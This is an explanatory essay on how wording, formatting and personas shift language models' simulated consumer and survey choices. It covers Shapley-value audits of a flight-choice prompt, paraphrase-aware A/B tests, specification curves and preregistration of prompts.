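Framing can shift a model's advice without reversing it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes the same probability as a gain or a loss in questions about high-stakes decisions. The wording changed the recommendation in 32% of 6,644 matched sets across seven models. In most of these cases, the loss wording moved the answer from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". A study that forced the models to choose "yes" or "no" would have measured a different effect.

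The main evidence on reasoning models comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly insensitive to whether the gambles involved gains or losses, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were more sensitive than people. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference.

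This test may change the outcomes as well as their description. Ge and colleagues count a respondent as consistent if its preference reverses between the gain and loss versions, which makes sense if winning $100 in one becomes losing $100 in the other. But a cautious person could reasonably prefer the safer gamble in both versions and would count as inconsistent.

The reasoning models were consistent, but they were not good substitutes for people either. Their choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a hypothetical agent that always maximises the expected payoff, while people's choices correlated with that agent's at only 0.14. Among the leading models, the closest match to people was Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model, with a correlation of 0.42.

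## Two flights: dividing a choice between the products and the wording

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi, a marketing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to measure how much of a language model's simulated choice depends on the products and how much on the rest of the prompt. In one of several tests, he put the word "only" before a price in a question about two flights to see whether it changed the model's choice. He first posted the paper in 2024 and largely rewrote it in 2026.

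The question asks which of two flights from Chicago to Atlanta the model prefers. Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, and Flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours, so choosing B means paying $50 for each hour saved. The prompt ends by asking for a single letter, A or B. This is one of 16 versions, covering every combination of the two prices and two travel times. In four versions the flights are identical. In ten, one flight is better on price, time or both and worse on neither. Only two versions involve a trade-off. Mohammadi built similar sets of 16 questions about hotels and smartphones.

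He ran them on four open models: Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Google's Gemma 4 in 31B and 12B sizes. He read the probabilities of A and B directly from each model, so random sampling can't explain the differences he found.

### Invisible characters and blank lines

Mohammadi first kept the wording the same and added four zero-width spaces, which are invisible characters, after the question. Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531, making that flight the more likely answer. Adding a fifth zero-width space lowered it to 0.500.

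Adding five blank lines to the prompt cut Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. A researcher who recorded only the more likely answer would have missed this drop. When Mohammadi tried every number of added line breaks up to 200, the probability ranged from 0.469 to 0.967.

In the same test, Gemma 4 31B's log-odds varied over a range of 5.19, the widest of the four models. The model still looked stable because its probability of choosing the cheaper flight never rose above one in a thousand. The variation in log-odds would make no difference to a forecast of how many people choose each flight, but it can affect a willingness-to-pay estimate based on log-odds.

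Formatting also affects tests that have right answers. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between the example questions in a prompt can shift a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points.

In the 2024 version of his paper, Mohammadi used the term "token noise" for the influence on a model's choice of words or characters that carry little information about the options. In the largest Llama 2 model, the opening word "The" mattered almost as much as the price of one of the flights. A slight rewording nearly doubled the probability of choosing the more expensive flight. Repeating a prompt does not average out token noise because, despite its name, it is not random.

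### Sharing an effect between two changes

Changing one detail at a time shows whether each one affects the answer, but the effect of changing several together often differs from the sum of their separate effects. When Mohammadi raised the price of Flight A by $150, Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it fell by 3.25. After ten small wording changes, the same price rise lowered the log-odds by only 2.50. These figures alone don't determine how to divide the combined effect between the price rise and the wording changes.

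He divided it with the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share a group's payoff among its members. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe it as a weighted average of what a player adds to every possible group of other players. Here the players are changes to the prompt, and the payoff v(S) is the shift in log-odds when a researcher makes all the changes in the set S. The Shapley value of change *i* is

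φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S contains the changes that come before *i* in a given order.

Two changes can be made in only two orders, so the calculation is easy to do by hand. Here the ten wording edits count as one change and the price rise as the other. Mohammadi's figures imply that the rewording alone raises the log-odds of Flight A by 0.50, that the price rise alone lowers them by 3.25, and that both together lower them by 2.00.

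| Order | Contribution of the price rise | Contribution of the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise first | −3.25 | −2.00 + 3.25 = 1.25 |
| Rewording first | −2.00 − 0.50 = −2.50 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.875 | 0.875 |

The two Shapley values add up to the combined effect, −2.00. If the changes did not interact, the combined effect would be −3.25 + 0.50 = −2.75. The difference of 0.75 comes from the interaction, which the Shapley values split equally between the two changes. The price rise lowers the probability of choosing Flight A from 44% to 3% under the original wording and from 56% to 10% under the new wording.

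The equal split is a convention that treats all players alike. A researcher who sees the price as the treatment and the wording as background might prefer to report −3.25 and −2.50 separately. Mohammadi reports such figures next to the Shapley values. A change's "alone" effect is its effect when no other change is present. Its "left-out" effect is the effect of all the changes together minus the effect of all the others without it.

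These two figures can show an effect that is lost in the average. Joining the two lines that describe the flights raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing Flight A by 0.38 when Mohammadi made no other edit, and lowered them by 0.38 when he had already made the other nine edits. The Shapley value was −0.08, which alone would suggest that the line break hardly mattered.

Such interactions are common in other models too. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided models' scores on multiple-choice questions into contributions from combinations of words. They made trivial changes to the template around the question, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". When the final answer changed, about half of the important contributions reversed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the contributions reversed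 sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

### Ten edits and a $150 price change

Mohammadi's "edit game" has 11 players: the $150 change in Flight A's price and ten presentation edits. Four of the edits change words:

- "the following" becomes "these"
- "costs" becomes "is priced at"
- "Flight" becomes "Option"
- "Answer with a single" becomes "Reply with one"

The other six change the layout or punctuation, for example by adding a blank line or putting the answer options in parentheses. He excluded a change from "do you prefer" to "would you choose" because it might alter the meaning. Each of the 11 changes can be present or absent, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 prompts for each flight question. He scored all of them, so these Shapley values are exact.

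The table shows the median size of the Shapley values across the 16 flight questions, in log-odds. The last column is the price change's value divided by the sum of the ten edits' values, ignoring signs.

| Model | Price change | Largest single edit | Price change relative to all ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.88 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Muse Glimmer | 1.51 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.42 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
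| Gemma 4 12B | 9.74 | 0.32 | 4.2 |

For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together outweighed the price change on half of the 16 questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change outweighed the edits on three quarters of the questions.

Saying that the edits "outweighed" the price makes their effect sound stronger than it is, because the sum ignores whether they push in the same direction. In Muse Glimmer's trade-off question, the absolute values for the ten edits add up to 1.16, but making all ten edits moved the log-odds by only 0.50. The sum also grows with the number of edits, so a researcher who tested 20 would probably find that they outweighed the price more often. No single edit had a median effect close to that of the price change.

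Still, a shift of 0.50 is large for a close choice. It raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 56%, and a market researcher could easily have written either version of the question.

### The value of an hour under 1,024 wordings

The edit game also shows how rewording affects willingness to pay. The ten presentation edits produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 wordings. For each one, Mohammadi fitted a regression to the log-odds from the 16 flight questions and divided the coefficient for travel time by the coefficient for price.

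| Model | Value of an hour, original wording | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $54.59 | $49.78 | $64.54 |
| Muse Glimmer | $60.85 | $46.95 | $85.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $50.94 | $44.09 | $56.51 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $50.83 | $45.24 | $59.78 |

Muse Glimmer's highest estimate was almost twice its lowest. The other three models' estimates stayed within 20% of the original one, varying much less than the changes in single answers might suggest. An edit that favours Flight A equally in every question changes the regression's intercept but neither coefficient.

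However, the estimates may be stable only because they reflect the ratio of the flights' price difference to their time difference. The prices differ by $150 and the travel times by 3 hours, or $50 per hour, and all four original estimates are close to that. The other products show the same pattern.

| Product | Price gap divided by attribute gap | Range of the four models' original estimates |
|---|---|---|
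| Flights | $50 per hour | $50.83–$60.85 |
| Hotels | $15 per mile | $12.05–$16.86 |
| Smartphones | $0.78 per GB | $0.68–$0.98 |

As Mohammadi notes, the formula does not force the estimates to match this ratio. They would match it if a model gave "cheaper" and "faster" about equal weight regardless of how much cheaper or faster a flight was. Then doubling the price gap to $300 would push the estimated value of an hour towards $100, and the estimate would reflect the study's design more than the value of time. Testing several price gaps would show whether this is happening, and would be a useful check for any simulated conjoint study with only two levels per attribute.

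### Forty-nine pieces of one question

The "word game" is a way to find what one answer depends on. Mohammadi divided the flight prompt into 49 pieces: its words, prices, travel times and line breaks, and some of its punctuation. The game starts from a prompt with every piece missing, restores the pieces one by one and records how the log-odds change. An underscore replaces each missing word. Testing every combination would require 2⁴⁹ prompts, or more than 500 trillion, so he sampled 1,000 random orders, which require at most 50,000 prompts.

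He summarised the results as an attribute share:

attribute share = credit of the two prices and two travel times / credit of all 49 pieces

where "credit" means the Shapley value without its sign. The table shows the medians for the 16 flight questions. The last column, calculated from these shares, compares an average price or travel time with an average other piece.

| Model | Attribute share | Credit per attribute value, relative to other pieces |
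|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% | 2.7 times |
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% | 1.1 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% | 6.8 times |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% | 4.0 times |

The attribute values received less than half of the credit for all four models and all three kinds of product. Their highest median share was 40.1%, for Gemma 4 31B on smartphones. But if credit were divided equally among 49 pieces, four attribute values would receive only 8.2%, so a share below half is not surprising in itself. Muse Glimmer's result is more striking, because a price or travel time received hardly more credit than an average word, comma or line break.

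In Muse Glimmer's trade-off question, the piece with the most credit was the "B." at the end of the answer instruction, at −1.30 log-odds. The "B:" that labels the second flight came next, at −0.95. No price or travel time exceeded 0.37 in size.

The starting point helps explain this. The 49 Shapley values add up to about −3.4, and the complete prompt has log-odds of −0.25, so with every piece missing, Muse Glimmer must have favoured A over B by about 3.1 log-odds, a probability of roughly 96%. The Shapley values divide up the fall in the probability of choosing A from 96% to 44%. Much of that fall may come simply from telling the model that B is a possible answer.

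### What a low attribute share means

Models can still respond to the products when the products' share is low. In all ten questions where one flight was plainly better, every model chose it with a probability above 0.9.

The left-out effects support the same conclusion. When Mohammadi removed one of the two prices or one of the two travel times from Muse Glimmer's otherwise complete trade-off question, the log-odds moved by 1.50 to 2.31. All four effects were in the direction one would expect of a shopper, as Flight A's low price and Flight B's high price favoured A, and the travel times favoured B. Yet the Shapley value of the $350 price was −0.03, slightly in favour of B. The attribute values account for about a quarter of the total when the left-out effects of all 49 pieces are added up, compared with 11.2% by Shapley value.

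The two measures differ because the Shapley value averages over prompts in which underscores replace many of the words, and "$350" means little in those prompts. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) similarly objects that Shapley values in regression depend on every possible smaller model, including ones nobody would use, and argues that leaving out one variable may be the better measure. Kumar and colleagues also argue that a model's responses to unfamiliar inputs may have little to do with how it handles normal ones. For a simulated survey, where the model always receives the complete question, the left-out effect seems closer to what a researcher wants to know.

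The share also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. Mohammadi tested this with Qwen.

| Division of the flight prompt | Players | Median attribute share |
|---|---|---|
| Every piece separate | 49 | 19.1% |
| Phrases, such as "costs $200," | 10 | 40.8% |
| Four attribute values and one block for all other text | 5 | 64.7% |

One reason is that the effect of a price depends on the words around it. In Mohammadi's hypothetical example, "costs" and "$200" have no effect separately but raise the log-odds by 2 together. Each receives a credit of 1, so half of the price's influence counts as wording. Treating "costs $200" as one player would assign all of it to the price. Grouping also lets opposite contributions within a block cancel out. However, grouping does not always raise the share, and Mohammadi constructs a case in which it falls from 40% to 37.5%.

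Qwen's median share also depends on what counts as an attribute. With the original 49 pieces, it rises to 75.7% if "flights", "costs", the option labels and other content words count as well as the prices and travel times. Replacing the underscores that stand in for missing words with blanks or random tokens made less difference, and the median stayed between 19.4% and 24.6%.

An attribute share is therefore useful for comparing models or prompts when the researcher has divided the choices in the same way. There is no basis for trusting a simulated choice just because its attribute share is above 50%, or any other figure.

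### "Only $200"

Adding "only" before the $200 raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Four invisible characters produced exactly the same change, so the increase may not be the framing effect it appears to be.

Mohammadi then added the word "only" to each of the 1,024 wordings. It lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 429 of them, raised it in 347 and left it unchanged in 248. The average effect was close to zero. In the wording that matched the original except for saying "is priced at" instead of "costs", adding "only" made no difference. The 248 unchanged cases may include effects too small to register, because Muse Glimmer's scores usually move in steps of 1/16 log-odds, or about 1.6 percentage points for a close choice.

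Mohammadi concludes from this that Muse Glimmer's framing effect comes from the wording rather than the word "only". His results for the other models look different. The table covers both trade-off questions, and Flight B is cheaper in the second.

| Model | Cheaper flight | "Only" made it less likely | No change | "Only" made it more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | A | 334 | 557 | 133 |
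| Qwen 3.8 27B | B | 958 | 66 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer | A | 429 | 248 | 347 |
| Muse Glimmer | B | 392 | 336 | 296 |
| Gemma 4 31B | A | 1,021 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B | 1,005 | 4 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 12B | A | 994 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | B | 1,009 | 9 | 6 |

The word "only" consistently made the Gemma models less likely to choose the flight it described. The models may associate the word with a sales pitch or a worse flight, though Mohammadi did not test why this happened. For Qwen, "no change" includes any shift of up to about 0.31 log-odds, because its scores could vary that much with technical details such as which prompts it processed together.

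A second phrase, "as much as", had a consistent effect even in Muse Glimmer. Mohammadi put it before the $350 price of Flight B, where it should have made the cheaper flight look better. Instead, it lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in all 1,024 wordings, whereas in Qwen it raised that probability in 988. Some framing effects persist across wordings and others don't, and testing a single wording can't show which do. Even the 1,024 wordings are combinations of the same ten edits, so they are far less varied than 1,024 independently written prompts would be.

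### "You are a consumer"

Mohammadi also put a persona in the system prompt. The table shows Gemma 4 12B's answers to the first trade-off question.

| Persona | Probability of the cheaper flight | Attribute share | Persona's share of all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 21.2% | |
| "You are a consumer." | 0.562 | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| A budget-conscious consumer who compares prices | Almost 1 | 45.8% | 12.6% |
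| The same, with age, job and travel habits | Almost 1 | 42.5% | 8.1% |

The sentence "You are a consumer" gives the model no tastes, income or age, yet it turned a strong preference into a nearly even choice. Adding five blank lines had moved the same model's answer almost as far. The presence of a system prompt may have mattered more than its content. Putting an irrelevant sentence in the same place would help to test this.

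The added sentence raised the estimated value of an hour only slightly, from $50.83 to $52.42. The trade-off question offers an hour for $50, which is so close to these estimates that the model should be nearly indifferent, and a small disturbance can change its choice. Adding the sentence would therefore have greatly changed the results of a study that reported the share of travellers who chose each flight, but not of one that reported willingness to pay.

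The budget-conscious persona reduced Gemma 4 12B's value of an hour to $24.83 and the other three models' values by 24% to 50%. All four changes were in the direction a researcher would want. A persona's own credit is a poor guide to its influence, because this persona received little credit but roughly doubled the attribute share. It seems to have worked mainly by changing how the model responded to prices and travel times.

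### Three steps and their cost

Mohammadi proposes a three-step audit for simulated choice experiments, in which a researcher stops as soon as a step has answered the question. The first step changes one detail at a time to see whether the answer changes. The second is the edit game, with the treatment, such as a price change, included as a player, and the third is the word game.

| Analysis of one choice question | Prompts needed, at most |
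|---|---|
| One change | 2 |
| Edit game with ten edits and a price change | 2,048 |
| Word game with four attribute values and one block | 32 |
| Word game with ten phrases | 1,024 |
| Word game with 49 pieces and 1,000 orders | 50,000 |

He advises researchers to write down the edits, the division of the prompt and the substitute for missing words before they see any answers, so that they can't keep whichever wording gives the result they hoped for. They can run fewer prompts by auditing only a sample of their questions. Brand and colleagues' main laptop study used about 867,000 prompts, and a full word game for one question would have added about 6% to that number.

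For a study of willingness to pay, the most useful part of the audit may be repeating the 16 flight questions in all 1,024 wordings, which requires no Shapley values. This takes 16,384 prompts and gives a range in dollars, the unit the researcher will report. Shapley values are more helpful when the range is wide and the researcher wants to know which edits are responsible.

The audit is harder to run when a model's token probabilities are unavailable, because the researcher has to estimate them from repeated answers. A model that reasons before answering presents the same problem, since its answer depends on the reasoning it happens to generate.

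### Larger models, more reasoning and real travellers

The four models are fairly small, and Mohammadi turned their reasoning off or, for Muse Glimmer, set it to the lowest level. Stronger models might depend less on wording. Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found that larger models and those with additional training on example answers were less sensitive to changes in the template. The improvement was mostly limited to the contributions of small groups of words, which were already the more stable ones.

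More reasoning may also help. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* examines whether models' choices between gambles agree with the values they put on them, which is a different kind of consistency from giving the same answer when the wording changes. The rate of disagreement fell from 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7% at the highest.

Average results do not always depend on wording at a low reasoning setting. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models at their lowest settings on 262 paraphrased questions, such as whether to attend first to a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. Paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable shift in the models' average choices. This is compatible with Mohammadi's results, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out across many questions, as the effects of "only" did across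 Muse Glimmer's wordings.

His questions are also simpler than those in most conjoint studies, with two attributes and two levels each. Flight A always comes first, so his results mix order bias with label bias. He compares only the probabilities of A and B, which leaves out any other way the model might have begun its answer. For at least one of the 48 original questions, Gemma 4 12B gave the two letters a combined probability of 5.4%.

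Mohammadi did not ask people the questions, so his results can't show whether wording affects the models more than it affects travellers. People could not sensibly answer the word game's prompts full of underscores, but they could take part in an edit game. Researchers could randomly assign travellers to a few of the wordings, with and without "only", and test whether the wording changes their choices as much as it changes the models' choices.

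## Message tests and opinion surveys: drawing conclusions across many wordings

Mohammadi asked one flight question in 1,024 wordings and got a range of answers. A company that tests two advertising slogans on simulated customers usually wants to know which slogan works better and whether the difference could be due to chance. The usual significance test assesses the role of chance for a single wording only.

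In a hypothetical test, a firm asks a model 5,000 times whether it would buy a toothpaste advertised with slogan A, and 5,000 times with slogan B. The model answers "yes" 56% of the time for A and 50% for B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 4 to 8 percentage points, so A looks clearly better. The firm then repeats the test with nine other wordings of the purchase question.

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
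|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B, in points | +6 | −4 | +3 | −7 | +1 | +5 | −5 | −1 | +4 | −1 |

Seven of the ten differences are statistically significant on their own, four in favour of A and three in favour of B. The average difference is 0.1 points. With 100,000 answers, the margin of error on that average is about 0.6 points for these exact ten wordings, but it is 3.2 points if the ten are treated as a sample of all the wordings the firm could reasonably have used.

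The reason is that the average over *M* wordings, with *R* draws per slogan for each, has the variance

σ_w² / M + σ_d² / (M·R)

where σ_w² is the variance of the true difference between wordings and σ_d² is the variance that a single pair of draws adds. More draws per wording reduce the second term and leave the first unchanged.

### Sneakers against sneakers

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) measured how often this problem leads to false conclusions. An A/B test compares people's reactions to two versions of something, such as a message. Here, 100 simulated shoppers each had an age, gender, occupation, income level and marital status. The prompt quoted a customer who wanted to buy sneakers or boots, and asked whether the shopper would personally be interested in the product. The sneaker message had 50 paraphrases and the boot message had 25. Ten open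 models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families answered every combination of shopper and paraphrase 20 times, for a total of 1.5 million requests.

To count false positives, Helm and Priebe split the sneaker paraphrases into two groups and tested for a difference between them. Both groups describe the same product, so a valid test at the usual 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time.

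The sign test, a common choice for such data, counts how many simulated shoppers prefer each message and compares the count with what coin flips would produce. If 33 of 50 shoppers prefer the same message, the result is significant. The test assumes that each shopper's preference is independent, but these shoppers all run on the same model and read the same paraphrases. If the word "trainers" puts most of them off, most will prefer the message whose paraphrases use it less. The test then counts 50 independent pieces of evidence, even though a few paraphrases caused the whole difference.

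Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that counts paraphrases instead. It pairs each paraphrase of message A with one of message B and calculates the difference in "yes" answers, averaged over all shoppers. The test statistic is the average of these differences:

T = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_M) / M

If the messages are equally attractive, swapping the labels A and B within a pair only reverses the sign of its difference. The researcher therefore flips the signs at random many times and recalculates the average, *T*, each time. The p-value is the share of flips that give a *T* at least as far from zero as the real one. In the slogan example, every possible combination of signs does, so the p-value is 1.

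The table shows how often each test found a difference between two groups of prompts that were both about sneakers. Each group had ten paraphrases, with five draws for each. The ranges cover nine models, since the tenth answered "yes" to everything.

| Test | 10 shoppers | 50 shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0–32% | 31–71% |
| Permutation test | 1–8% | 2–8% |

Adding shoppers made the sign test worse, because it gave stronger evidence of a difference that came from the paraphrases. Using ten paraphrases instead of five hardly helped. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, another standard choice, had the same problem.

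The permutation test assumes that the paraphrases of the two messages come from comparable pools, so that swapping them would make no difference if the messages were equally attractive. It also assumes that the paraphrases represent the wordings the researcher wants to generalise to. The paper's equations are slightly wrong because they give both messages identical paraphrase effects, which would cancel in the subtraction and leave the sign test valid. The false positives arise when each message has its own paraphrases, as in the sneaker experiment.

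The number of paraphrases also limits how small the p-value can be. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and at least two of them, the original and its mirror image, are as extreme as the observed result. The exact p-value therefore can't fall below 2/32 = 0.0625, however large the real difference is, and a researcher needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level. This contradicts one of the paper's theorems, which states that for any fixed number of paraphrases, the test will detect any real difference if there are enough shoppers. Helm and Priebe still report some significant results with five pairs, probably because their procedure draws sign patterns at random instead of listing all 32.

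### What a valid test costs

Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. Helm and Priebe estimated it by testing sneakers against boots. Each column below is based on 50 shoppers and a total of 10,000 answers.

| Model | 5 paraphrases, 20 draws each | 20 paraphrases, 5 draws each |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 11% | 35% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen 8B | 3% | 7% |
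| Qwen 32B | 29% | 90% |

Some of the gain comes from escaping the 0.0625 limit, but the variance formula also supports spending a budget on paraphrases before repeated draws. With five paraphrases and 50 shoppers, going from 5 draws to 20 changed the power by no more than one percentage point in any model. The low figures for Mistral 3B and Qwen 8B show that a valid test may need more than 10,000 answers when the effect is small compared with the influence of wording.

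Even a valid result applies only to the model that produced it. The 8B Mistral model preferred sneakers, while the 8B Qwen model preferred boots. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026), nine open models that chose between flights, restaurants and consumer products also rarely agreed with one another, though each model's most likely answers stabilized quickly under repeated sampling. The choice of model affected the results more than the wording did, so a firm that tests 20 paraphrases on one model may miss the larger source of uncertainty.

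### Reading a specification curve

When the model, persona and temperature vary as well as the wording, a single average hides too much of the variation in results. A specification curve charts the results of many specifications, each a complete set of these choices. The upper panel plots the estimates from lowest to highest, usually with confidence intervals. The lower panel has a row for every option, with a mark under each estimate that used it. If the marks for one wording cluster at the left, that wording tends to lower the estimate. If they are spread evenly, the wording makes little difference on average.

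*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) has a large example of a specification curve, though with real survey data. AI agents analysed the relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The curve shows all 4,392 specifications they tried, with seven kinds of analytic choice shown below it. Some estimates were positive and others negative, and no single choice separated the two. A chart of separate averages for each choice would not have shown this.

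If a researcher adds ten near-copies of one prompt to a specification curve, the curve gets ten more points near that prompt's result, and the median moves towards it. The points therefore can't be treated as results from independent studies. "80% of specifications favour A" is the share of the researcher's chosen specifications that favour A, not the probability that A is better.

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) applied the method to simulated answers to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies survey. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of example answers in the prompt. Their grid had 2,592 combinations across six models, and they report 600 specifications.

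The statistic η² measures the share of the total variance in answers associated with one setting. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16.0% and the model for 6.5%, and no other setting exceeded 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model accounted for the largest share. The gun-control figures imply that the separate effects of the six settings add up to less than half of the variance. The rest must come from combinations of settings or from noise, so fixing the framing alone would not make the answers stable.

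One conclusion held on all three questions: simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in a consistent direction. They did so in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases, compared with a chance benchmark of about 49%. However, the simulated gap between the parties was too large, at 1.71 to 2.17 times the real one on the questions that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed. Averaging over more prompts would not fix this, because an error that most prompts share does not cancel out. Predicting the direction is also an easy test, since most people already know which party favours gun control.

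### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at the universities of Bern and Oxford, compared data from 85 people with simulations of them set up in 252 ways. The participants had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The simulations differed in the model (nine options), the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the model saw all the questions together, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time.

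The two scores correlated at 0.26 among the real people. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1, with full demographics and one question at a time. When only the temperature changed, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher could not have known in advance that 1 was the right temperature.

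Some of the spread is noise, because 85 people is a small sample for estimating a correlation. If the true correlation were 0.26, samples of this size would very rarely give values below −0.1 or above 0.55, so noise does not explain the whole range. Noise also makes the human benchmark weak. When Cummins split the real participants in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other, the typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations.

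He then asked whether a configuration that did well on one measure also did well on others. The five measures, which form ten pairs, were how well the configuration ranked the participants on each of the two questionnaires, how closely it matched the distribution of scores on each, and how accurately it estimated the correlation between the questionnaires.

| Relationship between two measures | Pairs |
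|---|---|
| Better on one went with better on the other | 2 |
| Better on one went with worse on the other | 2 |
| No statistically clear relationship | 6 |

Even the two favourable relationships were modest, with absolute correlations of 0.25 and 0.39. Configurations that ranked people well on the first questionnaire tended to estimate the correlation between the questionnaires badly. Validating a prompt on average scores therefore gives a researcher little reason to trust it for relationships between variables, which a conjoint study needs to estimate.

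The configuration that most often beat the human half-sample included no demographic information. Every simulated participant got the same prompt, so any correlation between the scores came from random variation in the answers rather than differences between the participants, which suggests that the configuration's success owed more to luck than to simulating people.

Cummins's second study repeated a test from Argyle and colleagues' election research. The test compared how strongly pairs of survey answers, such as ideology and vote choice, were associated among real and simulated respondents. Cummins ran it for 500 respondents with 66 configurations, of which 53 gave enough usable answers. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. In the original simulation, the correlation was 0.72.

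The best configuration used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with a narrative description of each person. In the first study, the same model and temperature with full demographics had been among the poorer performers at estimating the correlation between the questionnaires. The best configuration did better than the original simulation on one measure (0.84 against 0.72) but worse on another, since the strengths of its associations were off by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 for the original.

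Another risk is that a configuration picked for its fit to some human data may fit other human data poorly. In the first study, Cummins chose the configuration that best matched half the participants. Its error was 0.003 on that half and 0.381 on the other half.

### Four more prompts for a conjoint study

Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2026) changed their prompt to see whether their main result held. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, they repeated two conjoint studies with five models, one about choosing energy policies and the other about choosing messaging apps. Each simulated respondent had the demographics of a real participant and answered 14 questions, each with three options and the possibility of choosing none. One attribute of the options was the percentage of friends who already supported the policy or used the app.

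From the choices, the researchers estimated an adoption threshold, the share of friends who must adopt something before the respondent does:

threshold = (utility of changing nothing − utility of the option's other attributes) / value of friends' adoption

For example, if changing nothing is ahead by 1 point and going from no friends to all friends is worth 2.5 points, the threshold is 40%. In both studies, all five models had lower average thresholds than people did, so a forecast based on the models would overstate how far a new app or policy spreads.

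The researchers then tried four alternatives to the main prompt:

- The simulated respondent saw the same sets of options as its human counterpart, instead of newly drawn ones.
- It saw those same sets with the options in random order.
- It read a background text that was 42% shorter for the policies and 45% shorter for the apps.
- It answered each question without a record of its earlier answers.

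The estimates changed slightly, and the thresholds stayed below the human ones throughout. This is good evidence for the direction of the difference, and the first alternative was especially useful because it removed a difference between the human and simulated studies. But Feng and colleagues could run the alternatives on only two of the five models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because by then two of the others were no longer available and DeepSeek had substantially updated the third.

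The four prompts also don't test the order of the attributes, which is a plausible cause. In the printed examples, the percentage of friends comes last in every option's description, and shuffling the options or shortening the background doesn't change that. If the models give extra weight to the last attribute they read, results from all five prompts would overstate social influence. One more run with the percentage first would test this. The alternative prompts also changed only one feature at a time, so they could not reveal interactions like those in Mohammadi's edit game.

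### Registering the prompts in advance

Feng and colleagues report all four alternatives, but readers usually can't tell how many prompts a researcher tried. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) used 2,430 specifications to test whether models' estimates move towards a number mentioned beforehand, an effect called anchoring. An anchoring index of 0 means no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a selective researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or movement away from the number. This range overstates the problem somewhat, because the specifications include different questions and anchors, which would change the effect in people as well.

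Her remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Her template asks for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the number of prompts tried during development. Researchers who plan to test several wordings must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards, along with a rule for combining the results.

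Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, since nothing else discourages a researcher from trying prompts until one works. She is convincing that the problem needs a remedy, but less convincing that preregistration would solve it. After registering a study with people, researchers recruit new participants, who may not behave like those in the pilot. If researchers tune a prompt on a model, register it and run it again, they will get nearly the same answer, because the second run samples from the same distribution. The template's question about pilot prompts addresses this, but only if researchers answer it honestly.

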